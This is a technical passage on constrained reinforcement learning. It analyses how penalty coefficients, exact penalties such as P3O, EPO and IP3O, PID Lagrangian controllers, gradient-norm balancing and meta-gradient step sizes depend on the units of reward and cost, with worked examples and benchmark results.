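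| Precipice Plunge | 50 | 609.65 / 408.35 | 441.61 / 399.14 | 196.93 / 2.29 | 203.46 / 1.20 | 2 |
| Detonator's Dilemma | 5 | 35.27 / 13.25 | 27.93 / 10.28 | 18.39 / 6.37 | 0.57 / 0.20 | 2, with little reward |

A penalty scale of 2 was too small for Collateral Damage, while a scale of 1 left the Armament Burden agent with almost no reward. In Remedy Rush and Detonator's Dilemma, a scale of 1 left costs slightly above the limit and a scale of 2 removed nearly all the reward, so a good value would be between the two.

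Some of the published rewards are too high. At a penalty scale of 0.1, the published reward in all six tasks exceeds what PPO earns when it ignores costs. In Precipice Plunge, for example, the published reward is 609.65, while PPO earns 243.42 when it ignores costs. The evaluation code probably subtracted a fraction of the cost and then added all of it back. Removing the surplus gives about 242 for Precipice Plunge at both 0.1 and 0.5, and brings the other tasks below their unpenalised scores too. The best scales in the table do not change.

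Small differences between neighbouring cells deserve little weight, because results varied even at the same scale. At a scale of 1, the Armament Burden agent earned 0.13 in the sweep but 5.47 in the benchmark's main experiments.

The sweep is consistent with λ* depending on the scales of reward and cost. The agent earns no reward for standing still in any of these tasks, so dividing PPO's unpenalised return by its unpenalised cost roughly estimates the slope of the return–cost frontier. This ratio is 0.09 for Armament Burden, 0.3 for Volcanic Venture, 1 for Remedy Rush, 1.9 for Collateral Damage and 2.1 for Detonator's Dilemma. The tasks with high ratios needed larger penalty scales than those with low ratios.

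Precipice Plunge is an exception. In the main experiments, the penalised agent took the stairs and earned 237.72 at a cost of 0.69, while the unpenalised agent jumped and earned 243.42 at a cost of 475.62. Jumping gains less than 6 points for about 475 extra units of cost, a slope of 0.012 points per unit, so a penalty scale of 0.1 should have been ample. Yet the agents trained at 0.1 and 0.5 still jumped. The jump earns about 242 points at a cost of about 400, so its reward exceeds its penalty at any scale below 0.6, and the agents seem to have stopped jumping only when the penalty exceeded the reward. Discounting may have contributed, because a jump earns its points at once and a careful descent earns them slowly. Training needed a coefficient more than 40 times as large as that slope.

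### Charging only for cost above the limit

In both sweeps, a coefficient above λ* did harm because the agent paid for permitted costs as well as excessive ones. An exact penalty removes that charge. The agent maximises

J_R − w × max(0, J_C − d)

where w is the penalty coefficient. A policy within the limit pays nothing, and a policy over the limit pays w for each unit of excess.

If w is at least λ*, no policy can score higher than the best feasible return. The proof has three steps:

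1. Replacing w with the smaller or equal λ* can only raise a policy's score.
2. Replacing max(0, J_C − d) with J_C − d can only raise it further, because the second expression is never larger. The result is the ordinary Lagrangian score at λ*.
3. With zero duality gap, the highest Lagrangian score at λ* equals the best feasible return.

The constrained problem's solution has no excess cost, so it pays no penalty and reaches this ceiling.

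In the earlier example of a cautious policy A and a careless policy B, where the limit is 25 and λ* is 1.8, the two penalties lead to these best policies:

| Coefficient | Ordinary penalty | Exact penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | return 100, cost 50 | return 100, cost 50 |
| 3 | return 10, cost 0 | return 55, cost 25 |
| 1,000 | return 10, cost 0 | return 55, cost 25 |

Up to the limit, each extra unit of cost adds 1.8 to the exact score. Beyond the limit, it adds 1.8 − w. If w is above 1.8, this is negative, so the best policy has a cost exactly at the limit. If w is exactly 1.8, every mixture from half B to all B has the same score. The coefficient therefore has to be strictly above λ* to rule out unsafe policies.

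The threshold λ* still depends on the units of reward and cost. If rewards are ten times larger, λ* rises above 10, and a coefficient of 10 is no longer large enough. B then scores 1,000 − 10 × 25 = 750, more than the even mixture's 550. If costs and the limit are ten times larger instead, λ* falls and a coefficient of 10 still works. Only underestimating λ* does harm, so a designer needs only an upper bound on it.

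The general bound on λ* is 100 for a discount factor of 0.99 and a slack of 1. This is often far too high for an ordinary penalty but good enough here. In theory, a designer could rescale the rewards to lie between 0 and 1, set w just above 100 and never tune it. The case for a large default is therefore much stronger here than for an ordinary penalty, and neither sweep contradicts it.

### P3O and its standardised advantages

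An exact penalty is harder to implement than an ordinary one. The excess J_C − d belongs to the whole policy, so the algorithm cannot simply subtract the penalty from the reward at each step. In P3O, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, instead add it to PPO's objective for each policy update. The algorithm repeats these steps:

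1. Run the current policy and measure its cost return.
2. Estimate the reward advantage and the cost advantage of each action, which are how much better and how much costlier the action is than the policy's average in that state.
3. Predict the new policy's excess cost from the current excess and the cost advantages of the actions it would make more likely.
4. Improve the reward, and subtract w times the predicted excess if it is positive.

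PPO's restriction on policy changes, known as clipping, applies to both reward and cost.

Zhang and colleagues tested P3O on a version of Ant-Circle with a cost limit of 50. P3O earned a return of 253.92 at a cost of 46.18. CPO earned 214.45 at a cost of 57.66, which exceeded the limit, and PPO with a learned multiplier earned 189.82 at a cost of 27.71. On a second task, in which a simple agent gathers apples and avoids bombs, P3O again had the highest return, with a cost of 0.51 against a limit of 0.5. Its results were stable over a wide range of coefficients.

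Those results come from a fixed coefficient on standardised advantages, not on raw rewards and costs. Zhang and colleagues subtract the batch's mean from the advantages and divide by its standard deviation, and they credit this step for good results with one coefficient across tasks. This makes the effective coefficient w times the standard deviation of the reward advantages, divided by that of the cost advantages. If rewards grow tenfold, so does the effective coefficient, matching the change in λ*. P3O's single coefficient therefore has no units, and its success is evidence for normalisation as much as for large penalties.

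In P3O's published formula, the predicted excess is the sum of the cost-advantage term and (1 − γ)(J_C − d), and the second term stays in its original units. If the code standardises only the advantages, multiplying all costs and the limit by 10 makes the second term ten times larger and leaves the first unchanged. The penalty would then stay active for longer within each update, so P3O would not be fully independent of the cost scale.

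Tomilin and colleagues later tested P3O on their game tasks. On the easiest level, it kept costs under the approximate limits in Armament Burden, Volcanic Venture and Remedy Rush. But its cost was 5.97 in Collateral Damage and 6.59 in Detonator's Dilemma, both above the limit of about 5. On the hardest level, the cost in Detonator's Dilemma rose to 7.49. An exact penalty with a large enough coefficient should not settle above the limit, so either the coefficient was too small for these tasks or the cost estimates were inaccurate.

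### The same coefficient on six control tasks

*Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), by much of the same team, introduces Unrolling Safety Layer (USL), a method that limits the expected future cost in every state rather than the average over an episode. A policy trained with an exact penalty produces an initial action, and a second stage adjusts that action in up to 20 small steps if its predicted cost is too high.

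USL used a penalty coefficient of 5 on all six tasks, which include a walking robot with a speed limit, a quadrotor and a self-driving car. Average returns without constraints ranged from 0.16 to 1,382 across these tasks. On the speed-limit task, learning curves were almost identical once the coefficient was large enough. These results at first seem to be strong evidence that one coefficient can work for very different reward scales.

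But λ* depends on the slope of the frontier, not on the size of the return. On the speed-limit task, the unconstrained agent earned 1,382 and broke the limit on 95% of steps, while USL earned 966 and broke it on 0.6%. USL gave up 416 points to avoid violations on about 94% of steps, which is less than 5 points per avoided violation if episodes last more than 88 steps. The same calculation gives much smaller losses per avoided violation on the quadrotor and driving tasks, where USL's total losses were about 7 points and 0.07 points. A coefficient of 5 was probably large for all of these tasks, so they don't test what happens when λ* is 50.

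The second stage also reduced violations. When Zhang and colleagues removed it, the speed-limit agent broke the limit on 5.05% of steps instead of 0.63%, where the target was zero. On the quadrotor task, the violation rate rose from 0.09% to 0.49%. They concede that the largest multiplier is hard to estimate and may be infinite in some critically dangerous states. Where it is infinite, no finite penalty is exact, so they treat the first stage's action as a starting point for the second stage to correct.

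### Estimation errors grow with the coefficient

The exact-penalty theorem assumes that the algorithm knows the new policy's cost. In practice, P3O predicts it from states that the old policy visited, and the prediction becomes less reliable as the two policies move apart. The P3O paper includes a proof that the resulting error in the objective is, in the worst case, proportional to

w × m × √δ

where m is the number of constraints and δ measures how far the new policy is from the old one. If w is ten times larger, δ has to be a hundred times smaller to keep the same bound. Zhang and colleagues therefore describe a trade-off: w has to exceed an unknown multiplier, but too large a w harms performance. Their alternative to a fixed value starts lower and raises w during each update up to a ceiling, which leaves the designer with a growth rate and a ceiling to choose.

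Sampling adds another error. In the two-policy example, each episode of the even mixture costs either 0 or 50, so an average over 100 episodes is typically off by about 2.5. Even with the policy exactly at its limit of 25, about half of all batches will have an average cost above the limit. An overestimate of 2.5 subtracts 5 points from the score when w = 2, but 2,500 points when w = 1,000, which is far more than the 90-point difference between the two policies' returns.

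When w is very large and the measured cost is over the limit, the update reduces cost and gives reward almost no weight. When the cost is under the limit, the update increases reward and takes no account of cost until the predicted excess turns positive. The agent may alternate between the two and never settle. PPO's clipping keeps each swing small, which may be why measured results have been better than the worst-case bound suggests.

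### Smoothed penalties

Gao, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Exterior Penalty Policy Optimization with Penalty Metric Network under Constraints*, find two faults in P3O. One is the sudden change at the limit. The other is that its penalty has the same slope everywhere above the limit, so reducing cost by one unit lowers the penalty by the same amount whether an agent is 100 units over or 1 unit over. They report that P3O reduced costs slowly when training began far above the limit.

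The EPO algorithm first normalises the excess cost. It uses a linear penalty for a normalised excess of up to 0.5, a squared penalty above 1, and an equal blend of the two in between. The linear part is necessary because a squared penalty is almost flat near the limit. In the two-policy example, a penalty of w(J_C − 25)² makes the best cost 25 + 0.9/w, which is above the limit however large w is. EPO also smooths the corner at the limit by replacing max(0, x) with log(1 + eˣ), which rises gradually from zero.

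Gao and colleagues compared EPO with other methods on eight tasks, with three runs for each. They report that EPO had better returns and fewer violations overall, although PPO with a learned multiplier got higher returns on HalfCheetah and Humanoid while its cost fluctuated widely. On one navigation task, they replaced the smooth function with the original one, which has a corner, and training became less stable. This supports smoothing, but the trade-off remains because EPO's error bound also grows with the strength of its penalty.

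IP3O, a 2025 algorithm by Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey, in *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, starts pushing the agent away from the limit before it gets there. Above the limit, the penalty is linear, as in P3O. Below the limit, it becomes a small bonus:

α(e^(x/α) − 1)

where x is the cost minus the limit, and so negative. The bonus levels off at α, which stops the agent from collecting ever more reward for being cautious.

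Hazra and colleagues state the same condition as for P3O, that the coefficient w must be at least λ*. But exceeding λ* now lowers the return, because the agent gains by staying below the limit. On a straight frontier, the best policy's cost is α × ln(w/λ*) below the limit. In the two-policy example with α = 0.5, a coefficient ten times λ* gives a cost of 23.8 and a return of 52.9, instead of 25 and 55. A coefficient a hundred times λ* still gives a return of 50.9. A large error in w therefore reduces the return only modestly, at least before accounting for estimation errors, and the bound on those errors again grows with w.

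The new setting, α, is measured in units of cost and sets how far below the limit the penalty begins. With α = 0.5, the slope of the penalty one unit below the limit is 14% of its full value, while with α = 0.1 it is practically zero. Multiplying the costs and the limit by 10 would put the same policy ten units below the limit, where even α = 0.5 has no effect. Hazra and colleagues kept the limit at 25 but used α = 0.5, 0.1 and 1.0 for three benchmark suites. When they lowered α from 0.5 to 0.1 on HalfCheetah and Humanoid, rewards rose and the agents frequently broke the limit. So IP3O is less sensitive to w but adds a second setting to tune.

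### When a large default is reasonable

A large default coefficient is reasonable for an exact penalty when the algorithm normalises rewards and costs, the limit allows some cost, and the agent can learn the task without greatly exceeding that limit. The coefficient then only has to exceed λ*, and an agent within its limit can explore without penalty. A designer should still take small policy steps and measure cost over many episodes, because a large coefficient magnifies prediction and measurement errors.

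There is no comparable case for an ordinary penalty. Achiam and colleagues also trained agents on two simple tasks with a learned multiplier that started at 1,000. The agents stayed within their limits, but the high starting value could substantially reduce their returns. The multiplier's step size was 0.01 and the limit on one of the tasks was 5, so on that task it could fall by at most 0.05 per update and would have needed at least 20,000 updates to reach zero. Over a run of a few hundred updates, the agent in effect had a fixed penalty of about 1,000.

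Exact penalties lose their advantage when the limit is zero. The excess is then the whole cost, so the exact penalty is identical to the ordinary one and the agent is again penalized for every mistake it makes while learning. Tomilin and colleagues tried a version of their tasks in which any violation ends the episode or brings a severe penalty. An agent trained with the cost subtracted from its reward had returns of 0.01 in Remedy Rush, 0.47 in Collateral Damage and 0.65 in Volcanic Venture, compared with 18.09, 10.12 and 15.47 for an agent that ignored costs. They suggest starting with a generous limit and lowering it to zero during training, so that the agent can learn the task before the penalties for mistakes become prohibitive.

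## Rewards multiplied by ten: the PID Lagrangian experiment

Stooke and colleagues trained one robot on one task with every reward multiplied by 0.1, 1 or 10, which isolated the effect of reward scale in a way the six-robot comparison could not. The training curves for cost and the learned multiplier were very different at the three scales. A correction to the policy update made the curves nearly coincide.

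In these runs, a rule called a controller adjusted λ to hold the cost return at the cost limit, as a thermostat adjusts heating to hold a room at a set temperature.

### Why dual ascent makes cost oscillate

Dual ascent adds a multiple of the excess cost to λ at every update, so λ reflects the running total of past excesses. Control engineers call this integral control, and Stooke and colleagues write the step size as K_I, the integral gain. The drawback is that λ keeps growing while cost is above the limit, even when cost is already falling fast.

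The effect appears in a simple model where the cost limit is 25, λ* is 1.8 and K_I is 0.01. Each update changes the cost by 1.8 − λ, so cost rises while λ is below 1.8 and falls once λ is above it. λ is 0 when cost reaches the limit.

Cost at first rises by 1.8 per update. It peaks at 43 after about 16 updates, when λ reaches 1.8. λ keeps rising because cost is still above the limit of 25. When cost returns to the limit, after about 31 updates, λ is 3.6, twice the value needed to hold cost steady. Cost therefore falls to 7 before rising again, and the cycle repeats about every 63 updates.

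In this model, λ peaks a quarter of a cycle after cost does. Stooke and colleagues found the same lag in a run on DoggoButton1, a task in which a four-legged robot with 12 joints must press buttons under a cost limit of 200. Cost and λ oscillated throughout that run. Sohrabi, Ramirez and colleagues (2024), in *On PI Controllers for Updating Lagrange Multipliers in Constrained Optimization*, saw the problem outside reinforcement learning too, when they trained a classifier with constraints. Momentum, which is commonly used to speed up ordinary training, did not fix the problem when added to the multiplier's update.

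### The PID update

Stooke and colleagues added two terms to the running total. At each update, their algorithm does the following:

1. It measures the cost return J_C and computes the excess, Δ = J_C − d.
2. It computes the recent rise in cost, ∂ = max(0, J_C − previous J_C).
3. It updates the running total, I ← max(0, I + Δ).
4. It sets λ = max(0, K_P Δ + K_I I + K_D ∂).

K_P is the proportional gain and K_D is the derivative gain. When both are zero, the rule is ordinary dual ascent starting from λ = 0.

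The proportional term depends only on the current excess, so it shrinks as soon as cost starts to fall. In the model above, setting K_P to 0.2 lowers the peak from 18 above the limit to 6.6 above it, and cost then returns to 25 without dropping below it. The integral term is still necessary because Δ is zero and cost is steady at the limit, so only the running total can hold λ at 1.8.

The derivative term responds to rising cost before the cost reaches the limit. It does not respond to falling cost, so it never slows an improvement. On PointGoal1, where a simple robot moves towards a goal past hazards, Stooke and colleagues raised the cost limit from 10 to 35 after 5 million steps. With derivative control, cost climbed to the new limit more gradually and overshot it less. They warn that the derivative term may be prone to instability.

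Measured costs are noisy, and the differences between them are even noisier. The algorithm therefore smooths the proportional term with a moving average that gives each new measurement a weight of 5%. It uses a weight of 10% for the derivative term, which compares costs 15 updates apart.

Proportional control is equivalent to an older method, which keeps dual ascent and also subtracts a quadratic penalty, (K_P/2)(J_C − d)², from the objective. The slope of this penalty with respect to cost is K_P(J_C − d), so the total weight on cost becomes λ + K_P(J_C − d), as it would with a proportional term in the controller. *Exploration and Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Achiam, 2021) derived this equivalence for training that proceeds continuously. *Dual Optimistic Ascent (PI Control) is the Augmented Lagrangian Method in Disguise* (Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) proved that the two methods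 also match update by update for equality constraints, and that they converge to the same solutions for inequality constraints. The proof requires one gradient step for each multiplier update, whereas Stooke and colleagues made eight passes over each batch. Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien also show that a larger K_P reduces oscillation but can make the policy's own optimisation harder.

### Keeping the policy's steps small

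When λ is large, the penalised objective J_R − λJ_C can change the policy too much in one update. Stooke and colleagues divide the objective by 1 + λ. With u = λ/(1 + λ), the policy then follows

(1 − u)∇J_R − u∇J_C

Here ∇J_R is the reward gradient, the direction in the network's parameters that raises reward return fastest, and ∇J_C is the same for cost. The two weights add to 1. At λ = 1.8 they are 0.36 and 0.64, and at λ = 100 they are 0.01 and 0.99. Dividing by a positive number doesn't change which policy is best for a given λ.

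The algorithm also trains separate critics for reward and cost. Achiam notes that a single critic like RCPO's may not keep up when λ changes quickly.

### A wider range of usable step sizes

Stooke and colleagues tested K_I at 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 and 1, with K_P at 0, 0.25 and 1. They used four tasks from Safety Gym, a set of simulated navigation tasks with hazards, and averaged four runs for each setting. They compared the settings by total excess cost over training.

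With dual ascent alone, a larger K_I made the oscillations smaller and faster, until they disappeared. This agrees with the model, in which both the overshoot and the length of a cycle are proportional to 1/√K_I. But large values of K_I lowered the return. On DoggoButton1 with K_I at 0.1, λ jumped between extremes from one update to the next, so the agent alternated between learning to earn reward and learning to avoid cost. Noise in the measured cost explains this well. If the measurement is 10 too high by chance, one update raises λ by 1 when K_I is 0.1, but by only 0.01 when K_I is 0.001.

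Proportional control reduced total excess cost on all four tasks whenever K_I was below 0.1. On DoggoGoal2, a harder navigation task for the four-legged robot, it removed most oscillation when K_I was above 0.0001. Returns stayed fairly high when K_I was below 0.1, so both results held at two of the five tested values, 0.001 and 0.01.

This wider range gives some protection against a change of reward scale. Multiplying rewards by 10 has the same effect as dividing the gains by 10, so a K_I of 0.01 would act like 0.001 and remain within the range, but a hundredfold change would put it outside. The tenfold change also weakens K_P from 1 to an effective 0.1, below the values in this sweep.

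### What scale does to the gains

λ is in units of reward per unit of cost. The excess, the running total and the recent rise are all in units of cost. Each gain multiplies one of them to produce a contribution to λ, so each gain has units of reward per cost squared.

All three gains therefore scale in the same way as RCPO's step size, and the starting value λ₀ scales in the same way as λ*. If rewards grow by a factor ρ, and costs and the limit by a factor κ, the new settings are:

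K′ = Kρ/κ² and λ₀′ = λ₀ρ/κ

Stooke and colleagues state the rule for rewards only.

The gains in this example are K_P = 0.2, K_I = 0.01 and K_D = 0. If the cost is 35, the limit is 25 and the running total is 100, then λ = 0.2 × 10 + 0.01 × 100 = 3.

| Change of units | Excess | Running total | λ with old gains | λ needed | Multiply gains by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 10 | 100 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
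| rewards × 10 | 10 | 100 | 3 | 30 | 10 |
| costs and limit × 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 30 | 0.3 | 1/100 |
| all three × 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 30 | 3 | 1/10 |

In the last row, rewards and costs are both multiplied by ten. This leaves λ* unchanged, so a fixed coefficient that worked before would still work, but the old PID gains now produce a λ ten times too large.

A change of scale also alters the damping. In the model, a K_P of 0.2 is just enough to prevent oscillation when K_I is 0.01. If rewards grow tenfold and the gains stay the same, the controller behaves as if K_P were 0.02 and K_I were 0.001 in the original units. Cost then peaks at about 62 instead of 32, drops to about 12 and keeps oscillating. If costs and the limit grow tenfold instead, K_P has the effect of a K_P of 20 in the original units. When cost exceeds the limit by one original unit, λ becomes so large that the next update lowers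 cost by about 20 units, and λ then falls to zero.

Dividing by 1 + λ adds a smaller dependence on units. Suppose rewards grow tenfold and the designer raises the gains to match, so that λ goes from 1.8 to 18. The policy's update keeps its direction but becomes 47% larger, because the factor that scales it rises from 1/2.8 to 10/19. When λ is zero, the update becomes ten times larger. An optimiser that divides each step by the recent size of the gradient, such as Adam, would cancel most of this difference.

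Gains are hard to reuse in another program for the same reason. Stooke and colleagues list a cost scaling of 1/10 among their settings. Someone using unscaled costs would need gains a hundred times smaller than the published ones if that scaling applied to both the policy update and the controller, or ten times smaller if it applied only to the policy update.

### The test on PointGoal1

Stooke and colleagues tested the effect of reward scale directly in PointGoal1, with a cost limit of 25. The robot earns a little reward for moving towards a goal and much more for reaching it, after which a new goal appears. They set K_I to 0.001 and K_P to 0.1, left out derivative control, started λ at 0 and trained for about 15 million steps at each reward scale.

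Without a correction, the three learning paths differed greatly. The multipliers were roughly a factor of ten apart, as the scaling of λ* requires. With rewards multiplied by 10, λ was still rising when training ended. The robot, task and costs were the same in all three cases, so apart from chance variation between runs, these differences must come from the reward scale.

In a second set of runs, Stooke and colleagues tested the scaling rule by varying both K_I and the reward scale, using dual ascent alone and no correction. Training followed the same course with K_I = 0.1 and rewards × 10, K_I = 0.01 and the original rewards, and K_I = 0.001 and rewards × 0.1. A designer who knows that the rewards have changed by a factor of ten can therefore restore the old behaviour by changing the gains by the same factor.

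The results also indicate that this version of PPO, unlike P3O, did not standardise reward and cost advantages separately. If it had, the uncorrected runs would have been nearly identical.

The experiment covers only half of the scaling rules, because Stooke and colleagues changed the rewards but not the costs. A designer moving to a new environment usually doesn't know ρ, since two tasks rarely differ by a single constant. Stooke and colleagues therefore looked for a correction that the algorithm could compute during training.

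### Balancing the two gradients

The correction multiplies the cost gradient by a factor β:

(1 − u)∇J_R − uβ∇J_C, where β = ‖∇J_R‖ / ‖∇J_C‖

The double bars denote the norm, or length, of a gradient. Multiplying ∇J_C by β gives it the same length as ∇J_R. Reward and cost therefore have equal influence on the update at λ = 1, where u is one half. At λ = 3, cost has three times the influence of reward, whatever units the two are measured in.

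If rewards grow tenfold, ∇J_R and β both grow tenfold. Both terms of the update then grow by the same factor, so its direction stays the same, and λ and the gains don't need to change. In the PointGoal1 test with β, the three learning paths were nearly identical across a hundredfold range of reward scales. On DoggoGoal2 with dual ascent, the paths were roughly the same for any given K_I.

The ratio can also adjust to changes within a single run. An agent's reward gradient may be small before it has learned the task and much larger later, so an ordinary λ has to be readjusted during training. Stooke and colleagues give this as a second reason for using β. This change in scale is also relevant to Tessler and colleagues' worry that a penalty suited to the end of training can swamp the reward at the beginning, because with β a given λ produces the same balance between the two gradients at both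 times.

If the limit binds at the solution of the constrained problem, and the solution is not at the edge of what the policy can represent, the reward gradient equals λ* times the cost gradient. β, the ratio of their lengths, is then λ*. So β supplies the conversion between reward and cost that the controller would otherwise have to find, and the controller's own λ should settle at 1. Stooke and colleagues therefore call 1 the obvious starting value, although they kept 0 in their experiments.

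The lengths of gradients in a network's parameters may be a poor guide to how much the agent's behaviour changes, so Stooke and colleagues also tried comparing policies. In this version, the algorithm computes one new policy from reward alone and another from cost alone. It measures how far each is from the current policy using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, and divides the reward policy's distance by the cost policy's. This also worked, but the learning paths were less uniform. One possible reason is that, for small steps, KL divergence grows with the square of the step size. With plain gradient steps, rewards ten times larger would therefore raise the ratio a hundredfold, although only a tenfold correction is needed.

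### The controller still reads raw costs

β removes the cost scale from the policy's update as well. If costs grow by κ, the cost gradient grows by κ and β shrinks by κ, so their product is unchanged. But β has no effect on the controller, which still computes J_C − d in the original units of cost.

In the example, multiplying costs and the limit by 10 still raises λ from 3 to 30 if the gains stay the same. The λ needed is now 3, because β already accounts for the change in scale. λ is therefore ten times too large, rather than a hundred, and cost's share of the update rises from 75% to 97%. The correct rule is K′ = K/κ, with no change to λ₀.

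OmniSafe, a library of safe reinforcement learning algorithms, has a version of this controller that also subtracts the limit from the average episode cost without normalising the result. A designer who uses β can reuse the gains after changing the reward units, but not after changing the cost from collisions per episode to collisions per thousand episodes. Dividing this difference by the limit would fix the problem, unless the limit is zero.

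### A fixed λ loses its meaning

With an ordinary penalty and a fixed λ, training stops at the point on the return–cost frontier where the slope equals λ. With β and exact gradients, λ no longer determines the stopping point in this way.

Training stops where the two parts of the update cancel. The reward part has length (1 − u)‖∇J_R‖. The cost part has length uβ‖∇J_C‖, and by the definition of β this equals u‖∇J_R‖. Two vectors can cancel only if their lengths are equal, so

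(1 − u)‖∇J_R‖ = u‖∇J_R‖

Unless the reward gradient is zero, u must be one half and λ must be 1. If the reward gradient is zero, β is zero too and both parts of the update vanish.

When λ is below 1, the reward part is longer than the cost part, so a small enough step raises the reward return even if the two parts point in opposite directions, however high the cost is. When λ is above 1, the cost part is longer, so every small enough step lowers cost. When λ is exactly 1, the two parts cancel wherever the reward and cost gradients point the same way. They do so at every smooth interior point of the frontier, so where training stops depends on where it started.

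In a simple example, a policy has one parameter x, the robot's speed, which ranges from 0 to 50. Its cost return is x and its reward return is 10x − 0.1x². The frontier's slope is 10 − 0.2x, which is 5 at a cost of 25. An ordinary fixed coefficient of 5 gives a cost of 25, while 4 gives 30 and 6 gives 20. With β, the cost rises to 50, where reward return is highest, if λ is 0.9, and falls to 0 if λ is 1.1.

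The controller can still reach the solution because it adjusts λ. λ rises above 1 when cost is above the limit, which brings cost down, and drops below 1 when cost is below the limit, which lets cost rise. Both stay constant only when cost is 25 and λ is 1.

But β removes some of the damping. With an ordinary penalty, the frontier is flatter when cost drifts above 25, so an extra unit of cost adds less reward and the penalty brings cost back down even before λ changes. With exact β, the cost gradient shrinks in step with the reward gradient, so this correction disappears. Near the solution, dual ascent on this example then behaves like the first model, in which cost oscillates without settling. Proportional control therefore matters more when the algorithm uses β.

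### What noise and smoothing change

In practice, training estimates both gradients from a limited batch of experience, and noise makes the estimates longer, on average, than the true gradients. If the noise is independent of the true gradient and averages to zero, the expected squared length of an estimate is the squared length of the true gradient plus the expected squared length of the noise. In a network with many thousands of parameters, the noise can easily be longer than the true gradient.

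β then depends mainly on the ratio of the two noise levels. If that ratio stays roughly constant as the policy changes, so does β. A constant β turns the update back into an ordinary penalty with coefficient λβ, and a fixed λ picks out a point on the frontier again. The protection against reward scale remains, since multiplying rewards by 10 multiplies their noise by 10 too.

To add noise to the one-parameter example, suppose its typical length is 40 for the reward gradient and 8 for the cost gradient. At a cost of 25, the true lengths are 5 and 1, and the measured ratio is √(25 + 1,600)/√(1 + 64), which is again 5. Averaging over the noise, training ends at these costs:

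| Fixed λ | Exact gradients | Noisy gradients |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 50 | 27.5 |
| 1 | wherever training starts | 25 |
| 1.1 | 0 | 22.5 |

With this much noise, a 10% change in λ moves the cost by 2.5 units, much as it would under an ordinary penalty. With less noise, the same change would move it further. Larger batches have less noise, so the effect of a fixed λ under β depends on batch size.

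Stooke and colleagues smooth β by averaging it over time, giving each new value a weight of 10%, so the values in the average are typically about nine updates old. In the example with exact gradients, the frontier flattens as cost rises, which makes the smoothed β somewhat larger than the current ratio. The extra weight on cost slows the rise but can't stop it for good, because if the policy stopped changing, the average would catch up with the current ratio and cost would start rising again. Smoothing also makes the noise argument more accurate, since without it a chance error in one batch would affect β and the gradients at the same time.

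The length of training also matters. In the example, with exact gradients and λ at 0.9, the reward and cost parts of the update nearly cancel, leaving about 5% of the reward gradient, so a run may end long before the policy reaches the extreme.

These effects would explain why fixed values of λ from 0.1 to 10 produced a range of returns and costs in Spoor and colleagues' experiments, even though every run used smoothed β. Exact gradients can't explain this result.

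β is least reliable when the policy rarely incurs any cost. The cost gradient is then close to zero and its estimate is mostly noise, but β stretches the estimate to the length of the reward gradient. If λ is zero, this does no harm. If λ is still high after an earlier violation, much of the policy's update goes in a random direction until the running total comes down.

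## Rules that adjust the multiplier's own step size and range

All three PID gains and any ceiling on λ depend on the units of reward and cost. Later methods automate some of this tuning by learning the step size, estimating a gain from measured costs, or solving for λ again after each batch. Most still have a setting in units of reward per cost, or reward per cost squared. One method has no such setting, but its ceiling on λ still had to differ thirtyfold between environments.

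### Learning the step size with a meta-gradient

A meta-gradient is the derivative of a training result with respect to one of training's own settings. Calian, Mankowitz and colleagues used one to tune the multiplier's step size, η, in MetaL, which they introduced in *Balancing Constraints and Rewards with Meta-Gradient D4PG* (2020). Each round has four steps:

1. Dual ascent computes a new multiplier, λ′ = λ + η(J_C − d).
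2. The networks take an ordinary training step on rewards penalised with λ′.
3. The algorithm measures an outer loss, L, on other recorded experience. In MetaL, this is the updated critic's prediction error.
4. The algorithm moves η in the direction that lowers the outer loss.

To find that direction, the algorithm differentiates through the training step itself. η changes λ′, which changes the penalised rewards and so the networks' new parameters, and those change the outer loss. By the chain rule,

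dL/dη = (J_C − d) × dL/dλ′

where dL/dλ′ includes the effect of λ′ on the updated networks. If cost is 10 over the limit and raising λ′ by 1 would raise the loss by 5, the derivative is 50, so η goes down.

In this example, the multiplier slows down just when it should be rising. This can happen whenever a larger penalty makes returns harder to predict, because the outer loss measures the critic's accuracy, not whether the agent meets its limit. When cost is below the limit, the sign reverses, so η grows and λ falls faster. This bias would matter less in the cases Calian and colleagues designed MetaL for, where the agent can't meet the designer's limit without failing at the task and the goal is a good compromise.

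The learned η is still in units of reward per cost squared, but a poor starting value does less harm than a poor fixed value because the algorithm can correct it during training. For example, an algorithm could store the logarithm of η and adjust it with Adam, whose steps are roughly the same size whatever the units of the loss. With steps of 0.001, it would take about 4,600 updates to correct a starting value that is a hundred times too small.

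Calian and colleagues report that MetaL consistently outperformed their baselines in four simulated control domains. They scored each method by its return minus a fixed penalty coefficient times the amount by which it exceeded the limit, so the comparison relied on a coefficient chosen by hand.

Meta SAC-Lag, which Honari and colleagues introduced in 2024, also uses meta-gradients, but it adjusts the safety threshold as well as how fast λ changes. It matched or outperformed other Lagrangian methods in five simulated environments, and it trained a real robot arm to pour coffee without spilling. Learning the threshold helps when the designer doesn't know what limit to set, but not when they have to enforce a given limit.

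Tying the step size to another setting is simpler than learning it. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trains a network that outputs a separate multiplier for each state. It adds a quadratic penalty to the objective and also uses the penalty's coefficient as the step size for the multipliers, which leaves one number in units of reward per cost squared instead of two.

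### Estimating disturbances from the cost

Active disturbance rejection control (ADRC) is a control engineering method that estimates the combined effect of everything disturbing a system and cancels it. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) apply it to λ in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*. They model the acceleration of the cost return as the sum of an unknown disturbance and the effect of λ. A component called an observer estimates the disturbance from recent costs, and the observer's gain, ω, sets how quickly the estimate adapts.

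The controller also replaces the fixed limit with a target, r, that starts at the current cost and moves smoothly down to d. If cost starts level at 75, the limit is 25 and the tightening speed is 0.1, the target is about 62 after 10 updates, 35 after 30 and 27 after 50. The multiplier is then

λ = (k₁ + ωk₂)(J_C − r) + (k₂ + ω)(rate of change of J_C − r) + ωk₁ × (running total of J_C − r) − (acceleration of r)

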